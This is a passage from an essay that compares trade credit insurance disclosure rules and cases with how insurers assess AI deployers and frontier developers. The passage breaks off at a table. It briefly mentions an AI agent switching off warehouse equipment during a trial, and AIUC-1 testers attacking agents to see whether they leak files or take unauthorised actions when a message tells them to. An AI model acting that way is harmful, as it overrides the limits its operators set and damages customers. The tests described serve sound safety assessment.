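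Suppose an insurer had covered £900,000 of a seller's sales to one buyer and then cut the limit to £300,000. The seller could buy another £300,000 of cover from the government, because the top-up could not exceed what the insurer still provided. If the insurer had cut the limit to £700,000, the seller could buy £200,000 and restore the original £900,000. If the insurer had withdrawn all its cover, the seller could buy nothing. The insurer also bore the first loss, which gave it a reason to be careful about which buyers it kept covering.

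Requiring insurers to sign the Statement to join the scheme put little pressure on them. Only four (Euler Hermes, Atradius, Coface and HCC) were offering the scheme by August, according to the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills's *Changes To Government's Trade Credit Insurance Top Up Scheme* (2009). At least four of the eight original signatories had therefore signed without taking part, perhaps to improve the industry's reputation. The published condition also required insurers only to have signed the Statement, not to be keeping to it.

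An insurer excluded from the scheme would have lost very little business. In August 2009 the law firm CMS, in *Further changes to Government credit insurance top-up scheme*, reported that 52 companies had bought £1.1m of cover. Insurance Times' *Limits changed and prices halved after low take up of cover*, citing the Financial Times, gave the same number of companies but put the cover at £7m. The larger figure is more plausible because the minimum top-up until then was £20,000, so £1.1m would mean almost every company had bought close to the minimum.

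By early December the total had reached £18m for 72 suppliers, according to the department's reply in Accountancy Age's *£5bn government trade credit scheme is branded a failure* (2009). The National Audit Office reported a final figure of £18.6m, under 109 policies for 76 suppliers, in *Support to business during a recession* (2010). This was less than 0.4% of the £5bn, although the department said it had never assumed the scheme would reach that level.

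The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, found that the department had "virtually no prior knowledge" of trade credit insurance. Those it consulted said that the scheme came too late and cost too much, that it did nothing for sellers who had lost all their cover, and that businesses had found other ways to cope. The price was high at first. At the original rate of 2%, a £300,000 top-up cost £6,000 for six months. If the buyer paid after 60 days, the top-up would cover £900,000 of sales over that period, or £6.67 per £1,000. Average claims in 2008 were £1.19 per £1,000, though the buyers in the scheme were presumably riskier than average. The government halved the rate in August.

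Edward Rimmer of Bibby Financial Services, which advances money against invoices, called the exclusion of sellers with no remaining cover "a glaring omission". Fabrice Desnos of Euler Hermes thought it sensible for the government not to accept risks that private insurers had refused. Even the British Retail Consortium, which dismissed the scheme as "too little, too late", told MPs it did not want a scheme that second-guessed the market.

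The government had in effect left decisions about cover to the insurers. According to the National Audit Office, 20 of the 109 policies ended early because the insurer withdrew the rest of its cover. A seller could therefore lose government-backed cover it had bought if its insurer changed its mind about the buyer.

France had started a scheme in November 2008. The National Audit Office calls it similar, but according to Post it went much further, offering full cover even where insurers had withdrawn theirs. It is unclear whether French insurers promised in return to explain their decisions, as the British ones did.

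### Whether insurers explained themselves better afterwards

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the Statement. The National Audit Office examined how the department designed and set up the top-up scheme, and the department planned a fuller evaluation for autumn 2010, but neither was a study of how insurers treated their policyholders. A useful study would have compared how often insurers gave reasons, and how quickly they settled appeals, before and after April 2009.

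The best available evidence is a 2010 discussion among insurers and brokers, published by the trade magazine GTR as *Roundtable*. Bryan Gibbons of the broker RK Harrison recalled that clients who asked why a limit had gone would hear "well it's a grade six", and often did not know what that meant. He said that proper explanations reached the market about six to nine months later. If he was counting from the cuts of late 2008, explanations improved around the middle of 2009, which fits the Statement's timing. But he blamed the earlier silence on a shortage of underwriters to answer the phone, and that shortage would have eased as claims fell.

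Some of the insurers accepted the criticism. Neil Ross of Chartis said that complaints about poor communication with policyholders were "in many cases justified", and that insurers had since introduced products that showed clients more of the insurers' view of each buyer. Desnos conceded that underwriters had perhaps spent too little time communicating with clients.

Nobody in the discussion mentioned the Statement, and insurers had other reasons to improve. The press had attacked them for a year, competition was returning, and several speakers worried about clients choosing to bear their own losses. No buyers took part, so the discussion offers no evidence of whether insurers had begun to explain themselves to the companies they assessed.

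Insurers did report getting more information from buyers. Desnos said that buyers had become much more willing to share their figures, and Trevor Williams, another underwriter, said that insurers now had "a vastly larger amount" of up-to-date information than two or three years earlier. The *Advice to Businesses* may have helped, but buyers had also just seen what could happen to a company whose suppliers lost their cover. Rupert Murray, a broker, said that insurers used to advertise how much information they held about their clients' customers, but that the crisis showed they did not know a great deal.

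### The 2021 joint statement

During the pandemic the government relied on contracts and money. Under the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *2021 Trade Credit Reinsurance Scheme*, the government bore 90% of insurers' losses on claims, up to a set amount for each insurer, and expected them to maintain cover in return. Insurers also had to forgo profits on the guaranteed business and pay no dividends or senior bonuses from it, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020). The scheme provided about £210bn of cover, according to the UK government's *Update on the Trade Credit Reinsurance scheme* (2021).

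On 26 May 2021, five weeks before the scheme closed, the government and the ABI issued a joint statement meant to prevent another abrupt withdrawal. The insurers agreed to work closely with "policy holders and their clients" and to seek out relevant information. They also agreed to adequately consider a business's recovery plans and growth prospects, the pandemic's effect on its sector and continuing government support, and to keep explaining their decisions "transparently and in good time".

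These commitments went further than those of 2009 in some ways. Insurers had now publicly agreed to deal with buyers, who are the policyholders' clients, as well as with policyholders. As the government summarised it, the promise to explain decisions no longer depended on a request, but the summary does not specify whether the explanation would go to the policyholder, the buyer or both. The government also undertook to monitor the level of cover in the market. But the commitments applied only while the scheme was closing.

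The CBI (2021) welcomed the joint statement but reported growing concern among businesses and called for clear guidance on how to keep their cover. The ABI had published advice on this twelve years earlier, so businesses had either forgotten it or no longer found it adequate.

The government said that it would review the market after the scheme ended to make sure the market was "leading to fair outcomes for consumers". It also commissioned London Economics' *Evaluation of the Trade Credit Reinsurance (TCR) scheme*, which covers how well the scheme worked and whether it was good value for money, a separate matter from whether insurers kept their promise to explain themselves. The scheme's finances were also hard to find out about. After the scheme closed, Cundy was still asking to see the numbers in *Covid-19 trade credit reinsurance schemes remain a mystery*, and argued that taxpayers deserved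 to know them.

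## What makes a company's answers to an insurer truthful

McCain broke no law when it refused to show Euler Hermes its current accounts, because a buyer does not have to answer its supplier's insurer. Policyholders have a duty to answer their own insurers, and in the UK a business buying insurance must also disclose what it knows about the risk, even if the insurer hasn't asked. If it doesn't, it can lose some or all of its cover.

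### The duty of fair presentation

The duty goes back to Carter v Boehm, an English case of 1766. George Carter, the governor of a British fort on Sumatra, had bought insurance against its capture by a European enemy. The French took the fort, and the insurer refused to pay because Carter had not disclosed how weak it was. The judge, Lord Mansfield, said the facts an insurer needs "lie most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only", so the insured must not conceal them. Carter still won. Mansfield thought the insurer could judge the danger of a French attack as well as Carter could, and had chosen not to ask about the fort.

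In the UK, the Insurance Act 2015 places a "duty of fair presentation" on businesses buying insurance. Before the contract begins, a business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision whether to take the risk and on what terms. The Act's examples include any particular concerns that led the business to seek cover. If an AI developer wanted a larger policy because a test result had alarmed its managers, it would probably have to disclose both the result and their concern.

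The policyholder can also meet the duty by disclosing enough to alert a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more questions. A developer might mention an unresolved finding in its security tests and leave the insurer to follow it up. But it must present the information clearly. The law firm Keoghs says this requirement prevents policyholders from dumping data on the insurer. The developer's statements of fact, such as "we ran these tests in March", must be substantially correct, while its statements of belief, such as "we expect the model to behave safely", need only be made in good faith.

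A company is taken to know whatever its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. It also ought to know what a reasonable search would have revealed, including information held elsewhere in the organisation. So a developer could breach the duty by omitting a red-teamer's alarming report, even if no senior manager had read it. It is uncertain how thoroughly a developer would have to search years of test records for the search to be reasonable.

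The duty to disclose ends when the contract begins, so the Act does not require a developer that discovers a danger a week later to disclose it until it renews or changes the policy. An insurer that wants to hear sooner has to include a term in the policy, such as one requiring notice of incidents.

### What a false or missing answer costs

Under the old law, an insurer's only remedy was to treat the policy as if it had never existed, which Keoghs call clearly disproportionate. Under the 2015 Act, the insurer must first show that it would have refused cover or offered different terms if the policyholder had made a fair presentation. Its remedy then depends on how the breach happened.

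| Type of breach | What the insurer would otherwise have done | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or reckless | Refused, or offered different terms | It can refuse all claims and normally keep the premium |
| Any other | Refused | It can refuse all claims but must return the premium |
| Any other | Added terms, such as an exclusion | It can treat the policy as if it contained those terms |
| Any other | Charged more | It can pay a reduced share of each claim |

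A breach is reckless if the policyholder did not care whether it was meeting the duty. The insurer has to prove that a breach was deliberate or reckless.

The formula for the reduced share is:

Share of the claim paid = premium charged ÷ premium the insurer would have charged

Suppose the software firm in the warehouse example paid £100,000 for its £2 million policy but forgot to mention that its agent had once switched off equipment during a trial. If the insurer would have charged £400,000 had it known, the insurer has to pay only 25% of the £2 million, or £500,000. The firm must pay the other £2.5 million of the £3 million it owes. If it can't, the warehouse's owner won't be paid in full, even though the owner made no false statement.

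This penalty is milder than it looks, because the firm paid only a quarter of the proper premium for the quarter of the cover it receives. If the insurer never notices the omission, the firm gets full cover for that same premium. So a firm that is careless but not reckless loses nothing on average. The deterrent comes from the rule on deliberate and reckless breaches, and its strength depends on how often insurers can prove that a breach was deliberate or reckless.

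Suppose the £400,000 premium reflects a 20% chance of a £2 million claim, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. A firm that lies about the trial pays £100,000 for cover that would be worth £400,000 on average if the insurer always paid. If the insurer proves the lie after three-quarters of claims and pays the rest in full, the cover is worth £100,000, the same as the premium the firm paid. If the insurer proves the lie less often, lying is profitable on average. It is still a bad gamble for many firms, because they buy insurance to avoid ruinous losses and their managers could also face a fraud case.

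The insurer can also ask for a warranty, which is a promise in the policy, for example to complete certain tests before every release. Under the 2015 Act, the insurer does not have to cover losses that occur while the developer is breaking the promise, but cover resumes once the developer fixes the breach. The insurer cannot refuse a claim over a breach if the developer shows that the breach could not have made that loss more likely. A developer that skipped a biological-weapons test would therefore probably still have cover if its model deleted a customer's files.

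American law varies by state, but an applicant generally has to answer the insurer's questions truthfully and has less of a duty to volunteer information, so in most states the insurer has to ask the right questions. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is closer to the UK because its insurance code requires applicants to communicate material facts. If a false answer affected the insurer's decision, the insurer can often rescind the policy, meaning cancel it as if it had never existed, even if the mistake was innocent. American insurers do not usually have the UK's option of paying a proportionate share, so a wrong answer can cost an American policyholder more than a British one.

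### Travelers v International Control Services

In April 2022 the American insurer Travelers sold a cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The law firm Reed Smith (2022) puts the policy at $1 million. ICS's chief executive had signed an application stating that the company used multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, for administrative access to its systems.

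In May hackers attacked ICS with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had used multifactor authentication only on its firewall and not on its server, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). On 6 July Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, arguing that it would never have sold the policy if it had known the truth.

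Travelers had some warning. Hackers had broken into ICS in December 2020 with an administrator's username and password, the kind of attack that multifactor authentication is meant to stop. ICS disclosed the attack in its application and said it had since improved its security. Travelers apparently accepted this without checking, since by its own account it learned the truth only after the second attack.

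The court never decided whether ICS had lied, misunderstood the question or answered it correctly. On 26 August the two sides jointly asked it to declare the policy void from the start, with no cover for "any person or entity", Insurance Journal reported. ICS gave up its whole policy within two months of the lawsuit, so the threat of rescission was clearly serious. But if Travelers' account is right, that threat had not led ICS to answer accurately in April. Data Center Knowledge's *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations* suggested that the case could change how underwriters treat customers' statements about their own security.

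### When the policyholder does not have the information

The 2015 Act places the duty of fair presentation on the "insured", which it defines as a party to the insurance contract. An AI developer therefore has this duty when it buys its own liability insurance. When the insurer covers a deployer or supplier instead, that company has the duty, and the developer has no duty to the insurer under the Act.

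A deployer must make a reasonable search, which can extend to information other people hold if that information is available to the deployer. A developer's unpublished test results usually aren't. A deployer that honestly reports no known flaws in a model has therefore probably met its duty, even if the developer knows of several. The insurer would then have to pay in full any claims those flaws caused.

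Trade credit insurers face the same difficulty. Suppose the food wholesaler in the earlier example had given the insurer false accounts without the packaging manufacturer's knowledge. The manufacturer has not breached its duty, so it still gets its €90,000. The insurer can sue the wholesaler for fraud, but the wholesaler is already in liquidation. Trade credit insurers have a particularly strong reason to check what buyers tell them, because an insurer usually has to pay when a buyer deceives it but can refuse the claim when its own policyholder does.

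Fraud law is also more effective against lies than against silence. A developer that declined to answer a deployer's insurer would usually be safe from a lawsuit, as McCain was. The insurer could threaten to withdraw cover from businesses that use the model, but only if it suspected a problem or objected to the refusal itself.

A deployer could fill some of this gap in its contract with the developer. If the developer promised that its safety information was accurate and complete, the deployer could sue over a false statement. After paying a claim, the insurer could take over that right, as trade credit insurers do. If the contract also let the deployer see the developer's test results, the deployer might have to disclose them to its insurer. A large bank might be able to negotiate such terms, but a small software firm that buys access on standard terms probably could not.

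### Greensill

Greensill Capital, a finance company, paid businesses' suppliers early and collected the money from the businesses later. Credit Suisse funds bought notes (tradable debt) backed by what those businesses owed. Greensill companies held trade credit insurance on those debts. The funds were "loss payees", meaning the insurer would pay claims to them, so their protection depended partly on what Greensill had told the insurer.

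BCC, an Australian underwriting agency, issued the policies on behalf of Insurance Australia, and the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine bought BCC in 2019. The cover applied to about 40 clients and totalled about $4.6 billion, according to Global Trade Review's *Greensill collapse rooted in insurance dispute, court documents show*. The cover did not renew automatically, and BCC eventually refused to renew it. Greensill collapsed in March 2021.

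Tokio Marine later announced that Greensill had fraudulently misrepresented material matters to BCC since at least September 2018, as reported in Claims Journal's *Japanese Insurer Tokio Marine Says Greensill Obtained Policies Fraudulently* (2022). The insurer told the other parties that the policies were void from the start. Insurance Australia also argued that BCC had exceeded its authority, for example by issuing a 24-month policy when it was allowed to cover risks for at most a year. Exceeding that authority would put a policy's validity in doubt even if every answer had been true. Credit Suisse insisted that the policies were valid and the insurers' claims unfounded, according to Global Trade Review's *Fraud claims resurface in Greensill insurance dispute*.

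By October 2025, eleven lawsuits claimed losses of about A$7 billion (roughly US$5 billion), according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Greensill Bank AG v Insurance Australia Limited* (2025). The insurers and the broker, Marsh, also blamed Credit Suisse for its own losses. In *Credit Suisse Virtuoso SICAV-SIF v Insurance Australia Limited* (2026), the court's questions for expert witnesses included whether a reasonable investor would have let Greensill arrange the insurance instead of arranging it itself.

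The court never ruled on these questions because the parties settled. Greensill Bank's administrators settled claims with a face value of about A$4 billion in May 2026, and the Credit Suisse funds settled theirs, worth A$2.8 billion, in September. Wood (2026), in *IAG settles final Greensill proceeding*, reports that the American firm White Oak settled the last case in October, over A$170 million. The terms are confidential. Marsh, which the funds had accused of misleading them about the cover, is reportedly paying most of the Credit Suisse settlement (Sellers 2026, *Marsh picks up the biggest share of Greensill bill*).

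No court therefore ruled on whether Greensill had deceived its insurers. Atkins (2026), in *Insurers avert Credit Suisse's giant Greensill claim*, had warned that if White Oak settled too, "vast reams of documents" were unlikely to be aired in court. A hospital that relied on an AI developer's insurance would be in a similar position to the funds, because its protection could depend on answers it had never seen. A dispute over those answers could last for years and end without a public finding.

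### Asking a developer about its tests

Suppose an insurer asks a developer, "Did you complete dangerous-capability tests before releasing this model?" These tests check whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a weapon or breaking into computer systems.

If the developer falsely answers yes, the insurer may find out only after the model has done harm and an investigator has compared the test dates with the release date. ICS's answer came under scrutiny within weeks of the policy starting, but a model could have a dangerous capability for years without anybody using it, while the developer paid too little for its cover. Even after a loss, an insurer using the 2015 Act would have to show what it would have done if given a true answer. With so little claims history, it could struggle to prove that unfinished tests would have quadrupled the premium. A written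 rule against covering untested models would make it easier to show what the insurer would have done.

The question is also vague enough for a developer to answer yes without lying even if it had tested an earlier version of the model, or tested the model without the tools customers can connect to it. It could also answer yes if it had completed every test and got alarming results. In the UK, the developer would normally have to volunteer those results, but it could argue that the insurer had waived their disclosure by asking only whether the tests were complete. The insurer's position would be weaker in much of the US.

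An insurer would do better to ask for the name and date of each test, the exact version tested, the results, the release date, and any tests the developer planned but did not finish. The insurer could check each answer against a record, and the developer would find it harder to claim that a false answer was a misunderstanding.

A developer can avoid bad results by not running the test. *The Duty of Fair Presentation* (2024), a guide from the Chartered Institute of Loss Adjusters (CILA), points out that a policyholder "cannot present facts he does not know". The 2015 Act partly addresses this by treating people as knowing what they suspected and deliberately avoided confirming. An insurer could use this rule against a manager who suspected a model could help make a weapon and postponed the test until the insurance was in place, if it could prove this, but not against one who had no particular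 suspicion and cut the test to meet a launch date. A reasonable search would not help either, because there would be no test results to find.

But the developer knows that it has not run the test, and it has to say so if the insurer asks. Whether it then runs the test depends on how the insurer prices the missing result. Suppose a test costs £50,000 and has a 30% chance of revealing a flaw that would raise the premium from £100,000 to £400,000. If the insurer charges untested developers £100,000, running the test adds £90,000 to the expected premium. Insurance then raises the expected cost of testing from £50,000 to £140,000, which gives the developer more reason not to test.

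If the insurer instead charges untested developers £190,000, the average premium for tested ones, testing no longer raises the expected premium. It can even save money if the developer can fix the flaw. If a £100,000 repair brings the premium back down to £100,000, testing costs £180,000 on average (£50,000 for the test, £30,000 for the expected repair and £100,000 for the premium), which is £10,000 less than not testing. But the insurer has to know which tests to ask about, and it cannot charge more for a missing test if nobody has thought of the danger.

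## What insurers of AI ask for now

An insurer can charge extra for a missing test only if it asks about the test, and many insurers don't know how their policyholders use AI. Most companies still rely on liability policies written before generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) came into wide use. Lawyers and insurers generally agree that these policies cover harm done by AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. If the software firm in the warehouse example had such a policy, its insurer would probably have to pay £2 million for spoiled vaccines, even though it had never asked about the agent.

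According to CSIS, insurers usually cannot see which models a policyholder runs, what it uses them for or whether it has safeguards. They therefore cannot price adverse selection or moral hazard.

Insurers' lack of information about AI is a large part of why they find it hard to cover. For more than four decades they have judged new risks against nine criteria called the Berliner framework. Generative AI fails three of them outright: the largest possible loss is too big, nobody has good figures for how often losses occur, and policyholders know far more about the risk than insurers do. CSIS considers the last failure the most basic because fixing it would make the others easier to fix.

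### Exclusions

An insurer worried about AI can ask policyholders more about how they use it, or stop covering it. Most of the visible activity in 2026 was insurers trying to stop covering it. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied to add AI exclusions to their policies, and by April state insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS, which drew partly on The Information. One reason is lawsuits related to generative AI, which rose almost elevenfold in the US between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, which sells AI insurance and so benefits if businesses worry about being sued.

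Many of these applications use three standard exclusions from ISO, a company that drafts policy wording for American insurers. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes all three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when the harm arises from generative AI. If the software firm's policy had this exclusion, the insurer would pay nothing for the vaccines, assuming the agent ran on a generative model. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so the insurer would still pay for the vaccines but not for libel by a chatbot. The third removes cover for injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work, which could include the agent.

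An insurer can apply any of these exclusions without learning how carefully the policyholder uses AI. A firm that tested its AI agent for six months loses the same cover as one that didn't test it at all, much as profitable British retailers lost cover in 2008 because of their sector. The insurer has to investigate only after a loss, when it may need to show that generative AI caused the damage.

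Insurers with permission to exclude AI won't necessarily do so. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers applying for permission would probably use the exclusions soon, but that nobody would know how widely until policies came up for renewal. CSIS thinks the exclusions could become normal for the first time in the next round of renewals.

Deployers that lose their general cover will have to buy AI cover from specialists who ask more questions, so insurers may end up with more information about AI. Cyber insurance developed in roughly this way. Insurers wrote narrow exclusions in the late 1990s, and a separate market for cyber cover grew up in the 2010s. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS says it never developed a way to verify that policyholders had the defences they claimed.

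### Cover for deployers

A few insurers already sell policies written for AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re, Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) have specialist products. CSIS calls this market boutique, with limits of at most $25 million to $50 million per policyholder. These companies have an interest in making their checks sound thorough, since the checks are part of what they sell.

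Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has the approach closest to a trade credit insurer's. Its aiSure product covers the measured performance of AI tools. Munich Re itself evaluated one of the tools it insures, which screens mortgages.

Suppose a software company sells a bank a tool that checks mortgage applications for fraud, and promises it will be right at least 95% of the time. Before insuring the promise, the insurer tests the tool on 10,000 old applications whose outcomes are known, and it gets 97% right. With that many cases, luck would change the result by only about a third of a percentage point either way, so the tool is more than 95% accurate on applications like those. Over the next year the bank uses it on 50,000 new applications and it gets only 93% right, making 3,500 errors, 1,000 more than the promise allowed. If the software company owes the bank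 £200 for each extra error, the insurer pays £200,000.

The insurer has good evidence here because it measured the same thing it insures. The main remaining risk is that the new applications differ from the old ones, perhaps because fraudsters have changed their methods. The bank and the insurer could also dispute the final count, since the bank gains by reporting more errors. But accuracy is only one part of safety. A tool that was right 97% of the time could still leak applicants' personal details, and a policy that covers only accuracy would give the insurer no reason to check for leaks.

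Armilla also evaluates models before it covers them. An evaluation goes out of date when the model changes, which is a particular problem for deployers. If the software company built its tool on a developer's model and the developer replaces that model in March, an evaluation from January applies to an outdated version of the tool. The insurer has to test again after each change or require the policyholder to report it.

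Beazley relies more on questions. Its underwriters now ask about a company's governance of AI as a condition of cover, according to CSIS. Such questions typically concern who approves a new AI tool, whether the company keeps a list of the tools it uses, and when an employee must review a tool's decisions. The answers can reveal a careless company, but they describe the deployer rather than the model. An underwriter who accepts them without checking is in the same position as Travelers when ICS told it about multifactor authentication.

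### AIUC-1

AIUC tries to combine the questions, the checks and the insurance. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, sets out safeguards under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. To get a certificate, a company has an outside auditor examine its controls, and testers attack its agent to see whether it leaks data, takes actions it shouldn't or produces harmful answers. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every quarter.

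The link to insurance is mostly commercial. Trout, Dattani and Kvist explain in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that small AI vendors buy insurance to reassure large customers. To win the contract, a vendor needs insurance, and to get insurance, it has to adopt the safeguards the insurer requires. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC and Trout has worked for it as a consultant, so all three have an interest in this argument. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it gives a vendor a reason to let outsiders attack its product regardless of how much it fears being sued.

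An insurer that sets the standard, arranges the tests and sells the policy can use everything the tests find, but it can also be lenient. Its incentive to be lenient depends on who pays the claims. AIUC would have a strong reason to fail bad agents if it lost its own money whenever a certified agent did harm. It would lose much less by passing a bad agent if other insurers bore most of the losses and it earned fees for each customer it certified.

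The tests have a clear advantage over a request for management accounts because they don't need the developer's cooperation. Euler Hermes could not work out McCain's latest profits without McCain's help, but a tester can learn something about an agent's underlying model by attacking the agent from outside. If the agent hands over confidential files when instructed to in a message, the insurer knows about the weakness whether or not the developer has admitted it. But the tests don't reveal what happened during the model's training, what the developer's own testers found, or what went wrong for other customers.

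### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own cover

Less is public about insurance for the developers themselves than about the other routes. The best-known figure concerns OpenAI, which reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Semafor notes that the figure is disputed. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that one person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower, but that everyone agreed it fell far short of what OpenAI might have to pay. In the same article, Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers did not "yet have enough capacity" for companies that provide models. He said they could not afford a developer's mistake that caused losses to many policyholders at once.

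A single settlement can exceed a policy of that size. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover. CSIS says the money is coming from Anthropic's own balance sheet, but *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) says the company's insurance did not pay for all of it, which suggests that insurers paid for some. EconoFact says the split is unclear. Because the claim was about copyright, an insurer could have judged the risk by asking where the training data came from, without seeing any safety tests.

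Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. In it, the company warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also told investors that a severe incident could bring liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust.

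These warnings are weak evidence about the policies. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned. The warnings do show that Anthropic has cover and doesn't expect it to be enough for a catastrophe, but not what its insurers asked or what Anthropic answered.

An insurer could start its questions from Anthropic's prospectus, which is fairly current. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had filed a third amendment by 17 November and that an earlier one added text about AI safety. But no regulator vouches for the contents. The cover carries the standard notice that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

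Insurers that sell directors' and officers' insurance have a direct interest in whether such a document is accurate, because they pay when investors or others sue a company's managers. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this insurance. A developer might tell investors that its safeguards work well while its own testers are reporting that they don't. If the truth comes out and the shares fall, investors may sue, and the insurer could have to pay. The insurer therefore has a reason to compare the public statements with the internal results before it sells the policy. It would worry less about a developer that openly admitted its safeguards were poor, because its concern is whether the statements match the results.

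There is no public record of a leading developer giving any insurer unpublished safety evidence. It may still have happened, because insurance applications are confidential. A developer might also prefer to keep quiet about it so that other insurers, regulators and people suing the company don't learn that the documents exist.

### Captives and self-insurance

A developer that cannot buy enough cover, or doesn't want to answer insurers' questions, can set money aside for its own losses. Some AI companies have considered using investors' funds for this, according to EconoFact. A $300 million policy equals about 0.2% of the $131 billion Anthropic has on hand, so losing one would barely affect the company.

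A captive, the developer's own insurance subsidiary, makes the arrangement more formal. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that more than 6,000 captives worldwide collect about $240 billion in premiums, almost a fifth more than two years earlier. Oil and gas companies pioneered captives some 50 years ago to insure against disasters, such as oil spills, that other insurers were reluctant to cover. Michael Serricchio of Marsh expects "explosive growth" in captives for data centres, which are often too large for traditional insurers and may be built where the risk of tornadoes or floods makes land cheap.

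Most of the growth Serricchio describes concerns buildings and construction, although he expects captives to take on some liability too. If developers used captives to cover harm done by their models, outsiders would get involved only if the captive bought reinsurance, which is insurance for an insurer's own losses. The reinsurer would then have money at stake and could ask for evidence before agreeing to cover the largest losses.

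AIUC's founders have proposed a variant in which developers would jointly own an insurer and review one another's incidents (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*). Each developer would then have a financial stake in how careful its rivals were.

### Why insurers struggle to judge frontier models

Even if a developer cooperated fully, an insurer would have trouble using the safety evidence to set a price. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who want to sell this insurance, concede that nobody yet has a good way to model the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Without one, they say, insurers cannot effectively reward good behaviour.

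Part of the difficulty is that showing a failure is rare takes a very large number of tests. If testers send a model 10,000 dangerous requests and it refuses every one, they can be about 95% confident that it complies with fewer than 3 in 10,000 requests of that kind. If users sent it a million such requests a year, it could still comply with up to 300 of them. To be equally confident that it complied with fewer than one in a million, the testers would need three million refusals in a row. These estimates assume that the testers' requests resemble those of real attackers, who will try things the testers didn't think of. The mortgage tool was much easier to insure because its errors were common, cheap and easy to count.

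Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models, are of limited help to insurers. As models improve, their scores get too close together to compare reliably. If one model gets 97% on a 500-question test and another gets 98%, the difference is five questions, which could easily be luck. A model may also score well because the questions were in its training data and it remembers the answers. An insurer would then have almost no basis for charging the safer developer less. Most benchmarks also measure what a model can do, and a higher score can mean that the model is more dangerous as well as more useful. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help criminals as well as legitimate users.

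Insurers have even less information when a model is not on general sale. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic told investors it might restrict or cancel a release if its tests or monitoring showed a need for more testing. The US government has also used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, according to CSIS. Such restrictions may well make the public safer, but an insurer without access to a model cannot test it and has to rely on the developer's description or the opinions of those who have access.

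Insurance Times quotes a commentator who took the second approach to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. He suspected that Anthropic was both describing a real jump in ability and promoting itself as the responsible developer. He was persuaded because "banks and regulators are taking it seriously". This is sensible if the banks have tested the model themselves. If they are reacting to Anthropic's announcement, or to one another, the insurer is getting the developer's claims second-hand. In either case, their concern shows that the model is powerful but not how often its safeguards fail.

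### What insurers of developers' suppliers can learn

Insuring suppliers against a developer's failure to pay is more familiar work for insurers, but the sums have grown. Anthropic's amended prospectus puts its commitments to buy computing power at $895.4 billion, according to Rijo. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing power. Because a developer's finances can change this fast, an insurer would learn very little from accounts as old as McCain's.

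Some of the useful information is in other companies' documents. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, pieces together several of Anthropic's contracts from its suppliers' filings. SpaceX's prospectus describes an agreement worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. TeraWulf, a data centre company, disclosed a 20-year lease in Kentucky. CoreWeave announced a deal reportedly worth $6.8 billion in a press release but did not describe it in its regulatory filings. An insurer that covered several of these suppliers could ask each for its contract and add up what Anthropic owed, as trade credit insurers already do with overdue invoices.

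The terms of those contracts affect how much the insurer needs to know. If Anthropic had 60 days to pay SpaceX, SpaceX would be owed about $2.5 billion at any time, and it could stop supplying within three months if it became worried. A data centre owner with a 20-year lease has much more to lose if the tenant fails in year five, and a one-year credit policy would have expired by then.

Guarantees also shift the work of questioning an AI developer to the guarantor. According to capefearadvisors, a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip maker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Lenders and their insurers can claim most of that money from Broadcom if the company defaults, so they have less need to examine Anthropic. Broadcom, which is not an insurer, now has the strongest reason to question Anthropic.

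Nothing published about this market suggests that suppliers' insurers have asked a developer for safety tests. They would want to know about a danger that could ruin the developer, but their short-term interests can conflict with safety. If Anthropic postponed a new model by six months because of alarming test results, it would lose sales while still paying for computing power. A supplier's insurer could easily treat the delay as a reason to cut cover.

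### How AI insurance compares with trade credit insurance

| | Trade credit insurance | AI cover for deployers | Liability cover for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
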